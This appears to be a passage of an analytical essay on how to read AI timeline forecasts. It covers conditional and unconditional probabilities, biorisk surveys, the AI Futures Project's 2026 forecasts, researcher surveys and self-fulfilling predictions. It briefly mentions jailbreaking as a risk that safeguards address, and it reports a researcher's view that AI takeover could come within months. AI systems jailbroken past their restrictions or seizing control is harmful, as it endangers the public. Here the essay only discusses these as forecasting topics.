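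Chen and colleagues proved that a market can reward honest forecasts about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Their method divides each payment by the probability that the manager would choose the option she took. An option with a 1% chance therefore pays 100 times the usual amount when it is chosen, which exactly makes up for the 99% of cases in which the expert earns nothing from it. As the chance of taking a bad option shrinks towards zero, the most that the manager could have to pay grows without limit, so she can't keep both that chance and her maximum payment small.

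The cheaper repairs each give something up:

- Hanson would randomly reject about 5% of the changes that a market had approved, because failing to make a change usually costs less than making a bad one. This gives good estimates of what happens without the change, but those for adopting it may still be biased.
- Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, showed that a decision-maker can often get an honest recommendation from a single expert without randomizing. She then has one person's advice, without the market's forecast for each option.
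- Separate markets for each value of the confounder, such as fast and slow progress, would reproduce the four rows of the table above. Dynomight dislikes this because it works only if the organiser thinks of every confounder, and avoids adjusting for anything that the decision itself affects.

Random choice isn't feasible for an AI pause because it helps only when the decision-makers agree to take part. A commenter on the blog post *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* raised this objection. He wanted to know what would happen if Apple sued him, but he couldn't make Apple decide by rolling a die. Similarly, a forecaster can't make the United States and China decide on a pause at random. So for most AI policies, people have to ask forecasters directly and word the question so that the forecasters imagine an intervention.

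### Forecasting epidemics with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that kills more than 100,000 people.

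| Condition | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test in early 2026 | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test, and the condition was one of thirteen about what language models could do. The generalists' answers were similar to the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* combines two measures in the last row's safeguards. Developers would have to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect those models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. Major economies would also require companies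 that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

The difference of 1.2 percentage points between the two rows doesn't measure how much risk experts think this capability adds. The 0.3% in the first row already includes futures in which AI passes the test. A forecaster who gave AI a 10% chance of passing would have to put the risk without a pass at about 0.17% to be consistent, so the difference between passing and not passing is more than 1.2 points. But much of that difference comes from what a pass would indicate about AI progress, rather than from the capability itself. AI that matched the virologists by early 2026 would be a sign of fast progress, and so of much more capable AI in 2028.

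The last two rows are better evidence of what experts think a policy would do. Both assume the same capability, which removes the most obvious confounder, and the estimated risk is about two-thirds lower with the safeguards. The institute concludes that such measures "could substantially reduce the risk". Most respondents probably also took the question to be about the safeguards' effect, but a respondent could have wondered why governments had passed a screening law. She would have raised her estimate if she imagined that they had narrowly escaped a disaster, and lowered it if she imagined that they were unusually competent. Even if every respondent estimated the safeguards' effect, the figures are only experts' beliefs about measures that nobody had tested against an epidemic.

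The capability condition came true almost at once. Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025. Someone who had learned nothing else should then have raised their forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%.

A later survey found no sign of such a jump. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 generalists, biosecurity experts and virologists about a slightly broader event, which also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The participants and the wording differed, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it is a reason for caution about using a conditional forecast to predict what people will think once the condition is met.

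The same respondents also predicted the result of a randomized trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Their median forecast was that 12% of those with only the internet would complete three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the 65 who answered a second survey after learning this, the median estimate of the risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues then asked them to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it, and the median rose to 0.7%. P(Y | X) is the right quantity here because the question is how much to learn from the trial's result, not how changing the result would affect the risk.

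### The 0.4% estimate for 2043

Some forecasters reach an unconditional probability by multiplying a series of conditional ones. In 2023 two authors used this method to argue that transformative AGI was less than 1% likely by 2043. They estimated a 60% chance of finding the necessary algorithms in time, a 40% chance of developing training methods that could learn fast enough, and a 16% chance of having computers that could run the result for $25 an hour or less. These three estimates multiply to 3.8%, and further steps reduced the final probability to 0.4%.

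Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. People find this hard to do, for the same reason that they misread the effect of a pause. Suppose that three steps each have a 90% chance in a world of fast progress and a 10% chance in a slow one, and that the two worlds are equally likely. Each step then has a 50% chance overall. But success at the first step is evidence of a fast world, so it raises the chance of the second to 82%, and success at both raises the chance of the third to 89%. The chance that all three succeed is 36.5%, almost three times the 12.5% that comes from multiplying 50% by itself three times.

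One critic compared the estimate to giving a 1 in 32 chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average, on the grounds that each of the five must be above its own average. The real chance is 1 in 2, because a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. In the same way, much better algorithms could make up for expensive computers. He also argued that AI able to do research could speed up the remaining steps, such as learning physical work.

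One of the authors replied that each probability they multiplied was conditional on success at the previous steps, and that some would have been far lower otherwise. He agreed that AI might first master AI research and then use it to learn other tasks. But he expected practice in the real world to remain a bottleneck, as it had been for self-driving cars, which despite huge investment were learning to drive more slowly than teenagers do.

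This reply addresses the first mistake, if they adjusted each figure enough, but not the critic's main complaint. A chain of conditionals gives the probability that every step succeeds. That equals the probability of transformative AGI only if AGI requires every step, at the stated level and by the stated date. Otherwise, forecasters have to add the probability of reaching AGI by a route around a step. The method also magnifies small differences in judgment. Ten steps at 58% each multiply to about 0.4%, while ten at 75% multiply to nearly 6%. The author thought the low total came from uncertainty about each step. But someone who is unsure about ten steps should also be unsure whether all ten are necessary, which raises the total.

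### Asking conditional questions well

Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have used forecasts too little, partly because a single overall probability doesn't show what an action would change. They recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, and combining these forecasts with scenario planning. They expect that senior officials will need to direct this, since it rarely happens by itself.

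The recommendation is sound, but forecasters answering a conditional question can give the 45% and 25% of the pause example as easily as the 27.5% and 50%. If the question is "What is the chance of AGI by 2030 if the United States and China agree to a pause?", forecasters may try to work out what must have frightened the two governments. A better question would have them suppose that the pause begins next month, for reasons unrelated to anything either government has learned about AI. It would also specify what the pause forbids and how long it lasts, and forecasters would give the probability without a pause on the same terms.

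Forecasters could also give separate answers for fast and slow progress. A government will probably have some idea which it faces by the time it seriously considers a pause. If progress has been fast, the useful numbers in the example are 90% without a pause and 50% with one.

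## Which kind of claim have published forecasters made?

Few forecasters word their claims that carefully, so readers often have to work out for themselves what a published date or percentage refers to. Five questions help:

- Which event is the claim about?
- Does it give a date or a probability?
- What does it assume about policy, or about anything else?
- Whose belief is it?
- What observation would settle it?

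A claim that leaves one of these unspecified can still be worth considering, but it is hard to compare with other claims, and averaging it with them can be misleading.

### The AI Futures Project up to August 2026

The AI Futures Project has published more of its reasoning than most forecasters, but even its claims are hard to classify. *AI 2027* opens with a prediction that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. This prediction about transformative AI has a deadline of about 2035 but no probability or condition. The scenario that follows is a different kind of claim, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call their "best guess" at what such a future might look like. Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten launch post, suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean there is about a 20% chance that AI develops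 at least that fast.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project said its members' own forecasts were for "what will happen in the world", which makes them unconditional. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, without stating any condition.

The January description turned out to be unreliable. Lifland and colleagues admitted in August that they had barely thought about slowdowns and had not all made the same assumption. They decided to forecast from then on what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and edited their supplementary materials to match. They thought this more informative than allowing for the likelihood of various degrees of slowdown.

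That is a reasonable choice, partly because people who know a lot about AI may know little about politics. But the older forecasts remain ambiguous, because the authors didn't identify who had assumed what. Between April and August, Kokotajlo's median moved from mid-2028 to November 2027 and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030. The new condition could account for part of this, but probably only a little, since people who had barely thought about slowdowns can't have been adjusting for them much, and the group had also adopted new methods.

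It also matters whether a date is a person's belief or a model's output, because a forecaster's own date can differ from their model's by more than a year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that its forecasters' views rested only partly on the model and partly on intuition. In January 2026, Lifland's median for Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was a year and a half earlier than the model's.

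### The November 2026 forecast

In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast from August, the most aggressive of the group's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

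They published a new forecast within days. It contains three claims that are easy to run together:

- The post's title is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". This gives a year, with no probability and no condition.
- All the authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will "likely" arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". SAR is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human research team in the world without AI.
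- They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028.

The authors attached the condition to the SAR forecast and didn't repeat it for TED-AI, but their August decision implies that it applies to both. The 35–65% range most likely covers the different authors' estimates. If so, at least one of them thought TED-AI would probably not arrive before 2028, even without a slowdown.

"No substantial deliberate slowdown" is also a weaker assumption than the one the group adopted in August, which was the fastest feasible path. A forecast that assumes it still has to account for unintended slowdowns, such as those caused by a financial crash or a war that cut off the supply of chips. A forecast for the fastest feasible path leaves these out. If the group was still forecasting that path, its probabilities are slightly too high for the condition it stated.

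Some of the evidence in the post is conditional in other ways. In the simulated futures where AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, the model's median for SAR was February 2027. That date depends on METR's estimate, and it moved later when the simulations also had to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May. The post also uses a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if there is a "software-only singularity", meaning that AI rapidly improves its own software without needing more hardware. From this, the post infers that SAR would arrive sometime in 2027. But the inference applies only if such a singularity happens, and much of the disagreement is about how likely that is.

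The other methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on data about one company, Anthropic, so the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent.

It is less clear how to settle the forecast, because SAR is defined by a choice that no company is likely to face, between firing all its human researchers and giving up AI. Outsiders would have to rely on what people inside each company think it would choose.

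### Replies to the November forecast

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put SAR in 2027 at "under 50%", though "not so far under". He presented this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project, and it may partly be one, but the project's "likely" is conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. He attached no condition to his figure and noted that timelines will lengthen if companies or governments limit the pace of progress. As in the earlier example, the same forecaster could give 60% without a slowdown and 45% overall. Mowshowitz did attach a condition to his forecast for 2028, saying that if "we do nothing to slow down", he would find it surprising but not shocking to see nothing close to SAR by the end of that year. Readers could take that to mean a probability anywhere from about 5% to 25%.

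Mowshowitz also summarized the views of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. According to the summary, Christiano thinks AI is on pace for very rapid progress, with "potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months", and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Takeover is a far more drastic event than SAR, so the two claims shouldn't be counted as forecasts of the same event. "Potential" could mean a 5% chance or a 50% one. "On pace" suggests that the claim assumes no change of course, which would fit with his call for a pause. Classifying the claim further would require a probability and a definition of takeover.

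In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) first reported the forecast's 35–65% range correctly, then shortened it to "they predict superintelligence in 2027". The shorter version drops the forecast's condition and turns a range centred on 50% into a prediction. Tadepalli replied that he didn't think this was likely, but a forecaster who gave it 35% could have said the same.

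The real disagreement is partly about which event the evidence concerns. METR measured progress in automating AI research. Many people with long timelines doubt that automating AI research would quickly produce AI that beats experts in every other field, because doing so would require slow-to-collect data from outside AI research. METR's report has no bearing on that doubt, so someone could expect SAR in 2027 and still think TED-AI is decades away.

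Tadepalli also questioned how much of the acceleration was due to AI:

- Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. If this had grown at twice its usual rate, one model implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to do this.
- In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their own work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculated that even a factor of seven would mean that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. OpenAI researchers who answered a similar question gave much lower figures, which imply a factor of about 1.3.
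- Google DeepMind's newest public models had largely caught up with its rivals', although its reported research automation looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. This suggests that help from AI is not yet what decides who leads.

The comparison with OpenAI is a little unfair. Its researchers said what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model, so the factor of 1.3 leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributes. The point about computing power seems stronger, insofar as METR had not ruled it out. All three arguments concern the technology, so they would lower the probability of TED-AI before 2028 even if nobody slowed AI development. They therefore challenge the AI Futures Project's claim, whereas an argument that governments will step in would not.

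### What the survey of AI researchers asked

The 2047 and 2116 dates from the 2023 survey of AI experts come from two questions with different assumptions. For the 2047 date, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". For the 2116 date, they asked other respondents about full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, but did not tell them to assume continued scientific activity. They asked both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

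The 2047 date is therefore conditional, but it is unclear whether the condition rules out a slowdown. A world war would count as a major negative disruption to science, but a treaty that paused the training of large AI models might not, especially to a respondent who approved of it. Two researchers who both expected such a treaty could give different answers because they interpreted the instruction differently.

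The missing instruction is unlikely to explain most of the 69-year gap. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which suggests about 30% by 2037. They gave full automation of labour 10% by 2037. If the two were the same event and a disruption would stop AI completely, the instruction could explain the drop from 30% to 10% only if respondents thought a disruption by 2037 was about 67% likely. It is hard to believe that most of them did. Grace and colleagues suggest other explanations. Respondents to the question about labour had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and some may have been thinking of physical work or of adoption.

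The answers also depended on the form of the question. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached, and the other half for the probability that it would be reached by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the researchers gave the two forms equal weight.

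Grace and colleagues arrived at 2047 by fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers and averaging the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgment. The result describes the respondents as a group and may not match any individual's belief. The group is also somewhat unrepresentative. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, reports in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that about 15% of the researchers it contacted took part. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents. A representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

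Readers can also easily mistake when respondents held these beliefs. The paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues appeared in a journal in October 2025, but respondents answered the survey in October 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in late October 2025 it still described those results as "coming soon".

### Forecasts about what a panel will think

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and generalists with strong forecasting records. It asks them whether and when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which avoids arguments about whether AGI has arrived. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100. If they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

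The institute defined AGI as commercially available AI that does better than 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is much more precise than most definitions, and the vote gives a clear way to settle the forecast. But in a footnote the institute described the milestone as AI that outperforms the top human at the vast majority of such tasks, which is a higher standard of skill. Someone who quotes the 2050 date could easily attach it to the wrong definition.

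The 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing by 2100 that AGI exists, not on any particular policy. It excludes every future without that agreement, whatever the reason, including a permanent ban, a disaster or a technical dead end.

The panel also answered a question closer to transformative AI, about how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture. The panel's answers to the AGI question imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (25% of 80%). The comparison is rough, because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but it suggests that many experts think AI could transform the world before most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, or without AGI at all.

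In an earlier question, from 2025, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress for AI in 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is misleading because the question asked about panellists' choices rather than the probability of each scenario.

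Bouchard (2025) argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the share of the panel expected to choose "slow" is different from the probability of "slow". A panellist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30%, and so should one who is 99% sure. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning. The two numbers would match if a panellist expected everyone to agree in 2030 and gave the average of the possible vote shares, weighted by their probabilities. If she gave the most likely share instead, she would have to answer 0% or 100%.

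Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the report, defended the question, saying that asking for a vote share makes it possible to reward accurate answers. The institute later corrected the wording, so that the average expert now "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard had also objected that even the slow scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and that there was no option for less progress. Murphy replied that the panellists were choosing the best match, so "slow" covers anything slower. This is a fair reading, but it means a vote for "slow" could come from someone who expects AI to stall.

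### Metaculus

On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can forecast when AI will meet written criteria for "weak" or "strong" AGI. Sarma and colleagues found that estimates based on criteria like these had shortened from 50 years to five, even when the criteria include robotics. The questions don't assume any particular policy, so a user who expects a slowdown should include it in their forecast. The published date combines the forecasts of the users who chose to take part.

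Forecasters may answer a different question from the one asked, even when it has written criteria. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, but he took this to mean something like TED-AI. The AI Futures Project later pointed out that the question might count as settled before TED-AI existed, so his 30% was probably for a more demanding milestone than the one Metaculus asked about.

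### Executives, and a book without a date

Executives' statements often become firmer as other people repeat them. *AI 2027* cites five-year predictions by company heads who had sometimes been more hesitant in their own writing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. In *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "possible" that superintelligence would arrive in "a few thousand days". From that date, 2,000 days ends in early 2030 and 5,000 days in 2038. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more definite in January 2025, when he told an interviewer that AGI was probably three to five years away.

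A claim that something "could" happen or is "possible" rules out almost nothing. To sort these claims, a reader needs a probability, a definition of the event and some idea of whether the speaker was allowing for regulation. In March 2024, Elon Musk posted on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. That date has passed, but people can still argue about whether he was right because he proposed no test.

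Anthropic has since made a firmer prediction, of powerful AI by early 2027, but it was still unclear what such a system would be able to do. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets Amodei's descriptions to mean that it would fully, or almost fully, automate AI research and most scientific research that people can do remotely, and invites correction if this is wrong. Such a system would exceed the requirements for SAR and might come close to TED-AI.

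Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) often comes up in arguments about timelines, although its main claim contains no date. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. Unlike a timeline forecast, this claim treats the arrival of AI as a condition rather than predicting it. The claim is equally compatible with superintelligence arriving in 2027, in 2070 or never, so a year of slow AI progress is not evidence against it. To dispute it, a critic has to argue that people could survive superintelligence built in this way.

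### The claims side by side

In the table, "missing" marks an answer that a reader would need before sorting the claim or checking it.

| Claim | Event | Date or probability | Condition | Whose belief | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Impact greater than the Industrial Revolution's | Within a decade | None stated | Five authors | Missing |
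| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Missing | Kokotajlo and Lifland, separately | What a company would choose |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | Fastest feasible progress | Three authors, separately | What a company would choose |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | "Likely" in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | All the authors | What a company would choose |
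| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Probably the same | Probably each author separately | Comparison with top experts |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 | None stated | His own | What a company would choose |
| Christiano, as reported by Mowshowitz | AI takeover | "Potential" in 6–12 months; probability missing | Probably no change of course | His own | Missing |
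| Tadepalli, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Not likely in 2027 | None stated | His own | Comparison with top experts |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science | Average of 1,714 researchers | Hard to observe, since nobody need build them |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 50% by 2116 | None stated | Average of 774 researchers | Hard to observe, for the same reason |
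| Metaculus | "Weak" or "strong" AGI | A range of dates | None | Users who take part | Written criteria |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 80% before 2100 | None | Median expert | A vote |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | The same | Median of 2050 | It happens before 2100 | Median expert | A vote |
| Amodei, 2024 | "Powerful AI" | "Could" be 2026; probability missing | None stated | His own | Missing |
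| Altman, 2024 | Superintelligence | "Possible" in a few thousand days; probability missing | None stated | His own | Missing |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AGI | "Probably" in three to five years | None stated | His own | Missing |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | "Probably" in 2025 | None stated | His own | Missing |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies | Neither | Someone builds superintelligence with current methods | Two authors | Building it |

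### What goes wrong when people pool these claims

The dates in such a table can't be meaningfully averaged, because they are for different events and rest on different assumptions. The average of 2047 from the survey of researchers, 2050 from the expert panel and Lifland's January 2030 is about 2042, which is not a forecast of any particular event.

Averaging can go wrong even when everyone is forecasting the same event and agrees about everything. Imagine two forecasters who both put the chance of a slowdown at 30% and share these beliefs about transformative AI:

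| Arrival by the end of | If nobody slows development | If somebody does | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| 2029 | 65% | 15% | 50% |

One forecaster publishes the end of 2028, her median if there is no slowdown. The other publishes the end of 2029, his unconditional median. Averaging the two gives the middle of 2029. If the probability of arrival rises evenly through 2029, both forecasters think there is about a 57% chance of arrival by the middle of the year without a slowdown, and a 44% chance overall, so that date is not the median for either question. It would be the unconditional median of a third person who thought a slowdown only about 17% likely.

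The same table shows how a published timeline can shorten even if the forecaster's beliefs don't change. If the second forecaster decides next year to assume no slowdown, as the AI Futures Project did in August, his published median will move from the end of 2029 to the end of 2028, and a newspaper could mistakenly report that he now expects AI a year sooner.

The expert panel's date of 2050 is a real example, with a different condition. The unconditional median is the year by which the overall chance reaches 50%. Since the experts give only an 80% chance of agreement by 2100, the conditional chance must reach 62.5% by that year, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. That is halfway between the 50% chance they give for 2050 and the 75% chance they give for 2065, so the unconditional median is roughly 2057. The calculation is approximate, because the median answers to different questions may come from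 different people, but it suggests that leaving out the futures without AGI makes the published date about seven years earlier.

Anyone combining forecasts should first convert them to the same event and condition, then average the probabilities for each year. For a policy condition, this requires each forecaster's probability of a slowdown and an estimate of its effect. The AI Futures Project chose not to build these into its forecasts, so readers who want an unconditional forecast have to supply their own estimates. For example, if there were a 30% chance of a slowdown that ruled out TED-AI before 2028, the project's 35–65% probability would fall to about 25–45%.

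## Can publishing a forecast change whether it comes true?

A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance that it comes true. It is self-fulfilling if publication makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if less likely. For example, a government that reads that transformative AI will probably arrive in 2027 may decide to slow its development, while an investor who reads the same forecast may fund work to speed it up. Anyone estimating the chance of a slowdown therefore has to account for the effect of published forecasts.

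### Banks, wheat and snow leopards

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton's definition requires the original belief to be false, but whoever spread the rumour can point to the ruined bank as proof that he was right. Merton called this a "reign of error". In another of his examples, which resembles some descriptions of the competition over AI, two countries believe that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's preparations with its own, and the growing stockpiles help bring the war about.

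Merton had discussed the opposite case, in which a prediction helps prevent what it predicts, in a 1936 essay, and later called it the "suicidal prophecy". Karl Marx predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised in response, and their unions slowed the trend. The philosopher Karl Popper called a prediction's influence in either direction the "Oedipus effect", after the myth in which a prophecy sets off the events that fulfil it.

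A prediction about nature can affect whether it comes true if people can act on it. Merton thought that only predictions about human affairs could do this, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, gives the counterexample of the snow leopard, which many scientists once expected to go extinct soon. Governments and conservation groups responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped classing it as endangered.

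In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck tried to define such predictions exactly. In his main example, an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe him and plant other crops, so the glut never comes. Buck called a prediction reflexive if it met four conditions:

- Its truth depended on whether it was public or private.
- Its being public or private was necessary for people to hold the beliefs that affected the outcome.
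- People believed it and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
- Something about its publication, or the consequences, was abnormal or unexpected.

The first condition doesn't suit probabilities, because a forecast of 45% is neither true nor false. A later definition by the philosopher Matthew Kopec requires only that publication change the chance of the event, which is the sense used here.

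Harel argues against Buck that nobody can observe what would have happened if a public prediction had stayed private. He would instead compare a theory's record before people believed it with its record afterwards. An economist could do this over many wheat harvests. A forecaster of transformative AI has only one arrival to predict, but could try the comparison on smaller milestones.

### When an accurate public forecast exists

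Reflexivity seems to make accurate public forecasts impossible, because publishing a forecast adjusted for the public's reaction causes a new reaction. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace this pessimism to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy.

Two papers answered him in 1954. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which can shift voters toward the leader or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* covered economic forecasts, such as those of prices. Both papers proved that an accurate public forecast exists if the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

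A graph shows why. The horizontal axis is the announced probability, and the vertical axis is the true probability after people have reacted to the announcement. An accurate forecast lies on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The curve can't be below the diagonal at an announced 0% or above it at an announced 100%. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast would be accurate even after people react to it.

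Suppose that arrival by the end of 2027 is again 60% likely without a slowdown and 10% likely with one. This time the chance of a slowdown equals the announced probability, *a*, because higher numbers alarm more people. Then:

True probability = (1 − a) × 0.6 + a × 0.1 = 0.6 − 0.5a

This equals *a* when *a* is 0.4, so the accurate forecast is 40%. Here is what happens to a forecaster who starts with 60% and keeps replacing her number with the true probability it produced:

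| Announced probability | Chance of a slowdown | True probability of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 30% | 30% | 45% |
| 45% | 45% | 37.5% |
| 37.5% | 37.5% | 41.25% |

Each correction halves her distance from 40%. She could also skip the corrections and solve the equation, if she knew how people would react.

Now suppose that governments slow development if the announced probability is 50% or more, and otherwise do nothing. The true probability is then 60% if she announces less than 50%, and 10% if she announces 50% or more, so no number she announces can be accurate. The closest she can get is just under 50%, which is still about 10 percentage points too low.

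A forecaster rarely knows exactly where such a trigger lies, so her probability of arrival falls gradually as the announced figure rises, rather than jumping at one point. If she thinks the trigger is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%, she can announce about 46%. That gives a 29% chance of setting off a slowdown, which makes her overall probability of arrival 46%. She wouldn't reach this number by repeatedly correcting her forecast. Announcing 60% would certainly cause a slowdown and lower the true probability to 10%, announcing 10% would raise it back to 60%, and she would keep alternating between the two.

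Buck overlooked this possibility. He took the 1954 theorem to mean that a forecaster could eventually reach an accurate forecast by repeatedly correcting for the public's reaction, if her corrections converged. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this was a tempting misreading. Their theorem shows that an accurate public forecast exists, whether or not a series of corrections would lead to it.

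### How often the theorem applies

Harel doubts that responses are continuous in practice. Shops charge $39.99 because demand drops suddenly at $40, and news reports round the vote shares in election forecasts, so the public never sees most of the possible values. Rounding is a minor problem for AI forecasts. In the first example above, announcing only whole percentages would cause an error of at most three-quarters of a percentage point. Sudden triggers are more serious, particularly if a law or treaty refers to a published probability. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing triggers for reassessing plans on observations instead, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Such a trigger doesn't depend on what forecasters announce, so it avoids this problem.

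The theorem also fails if people want the forecast to be wrong and can control the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani thought this was unimportant in practice. Harel disagrees and suggests that firms under price controls may create shortages on purpose to discredit the official who set the price. An AI company could similarly change the date of a milestone announcement to make a forecast of it wrong, though it would have to care more about embarrassing the forecaster than about timing the announcement well.

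The theorem has limits even without such motives. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that in a model economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

Randomising is a partial solution. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who chooses partly at random between forecasts can be right on average even if the response jumps. With the 50% trigger, she could announce just under 50% four times in five and exactly 50% the rest of the time. AI would arrive in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 50% overall, which would match her forecasts on average.

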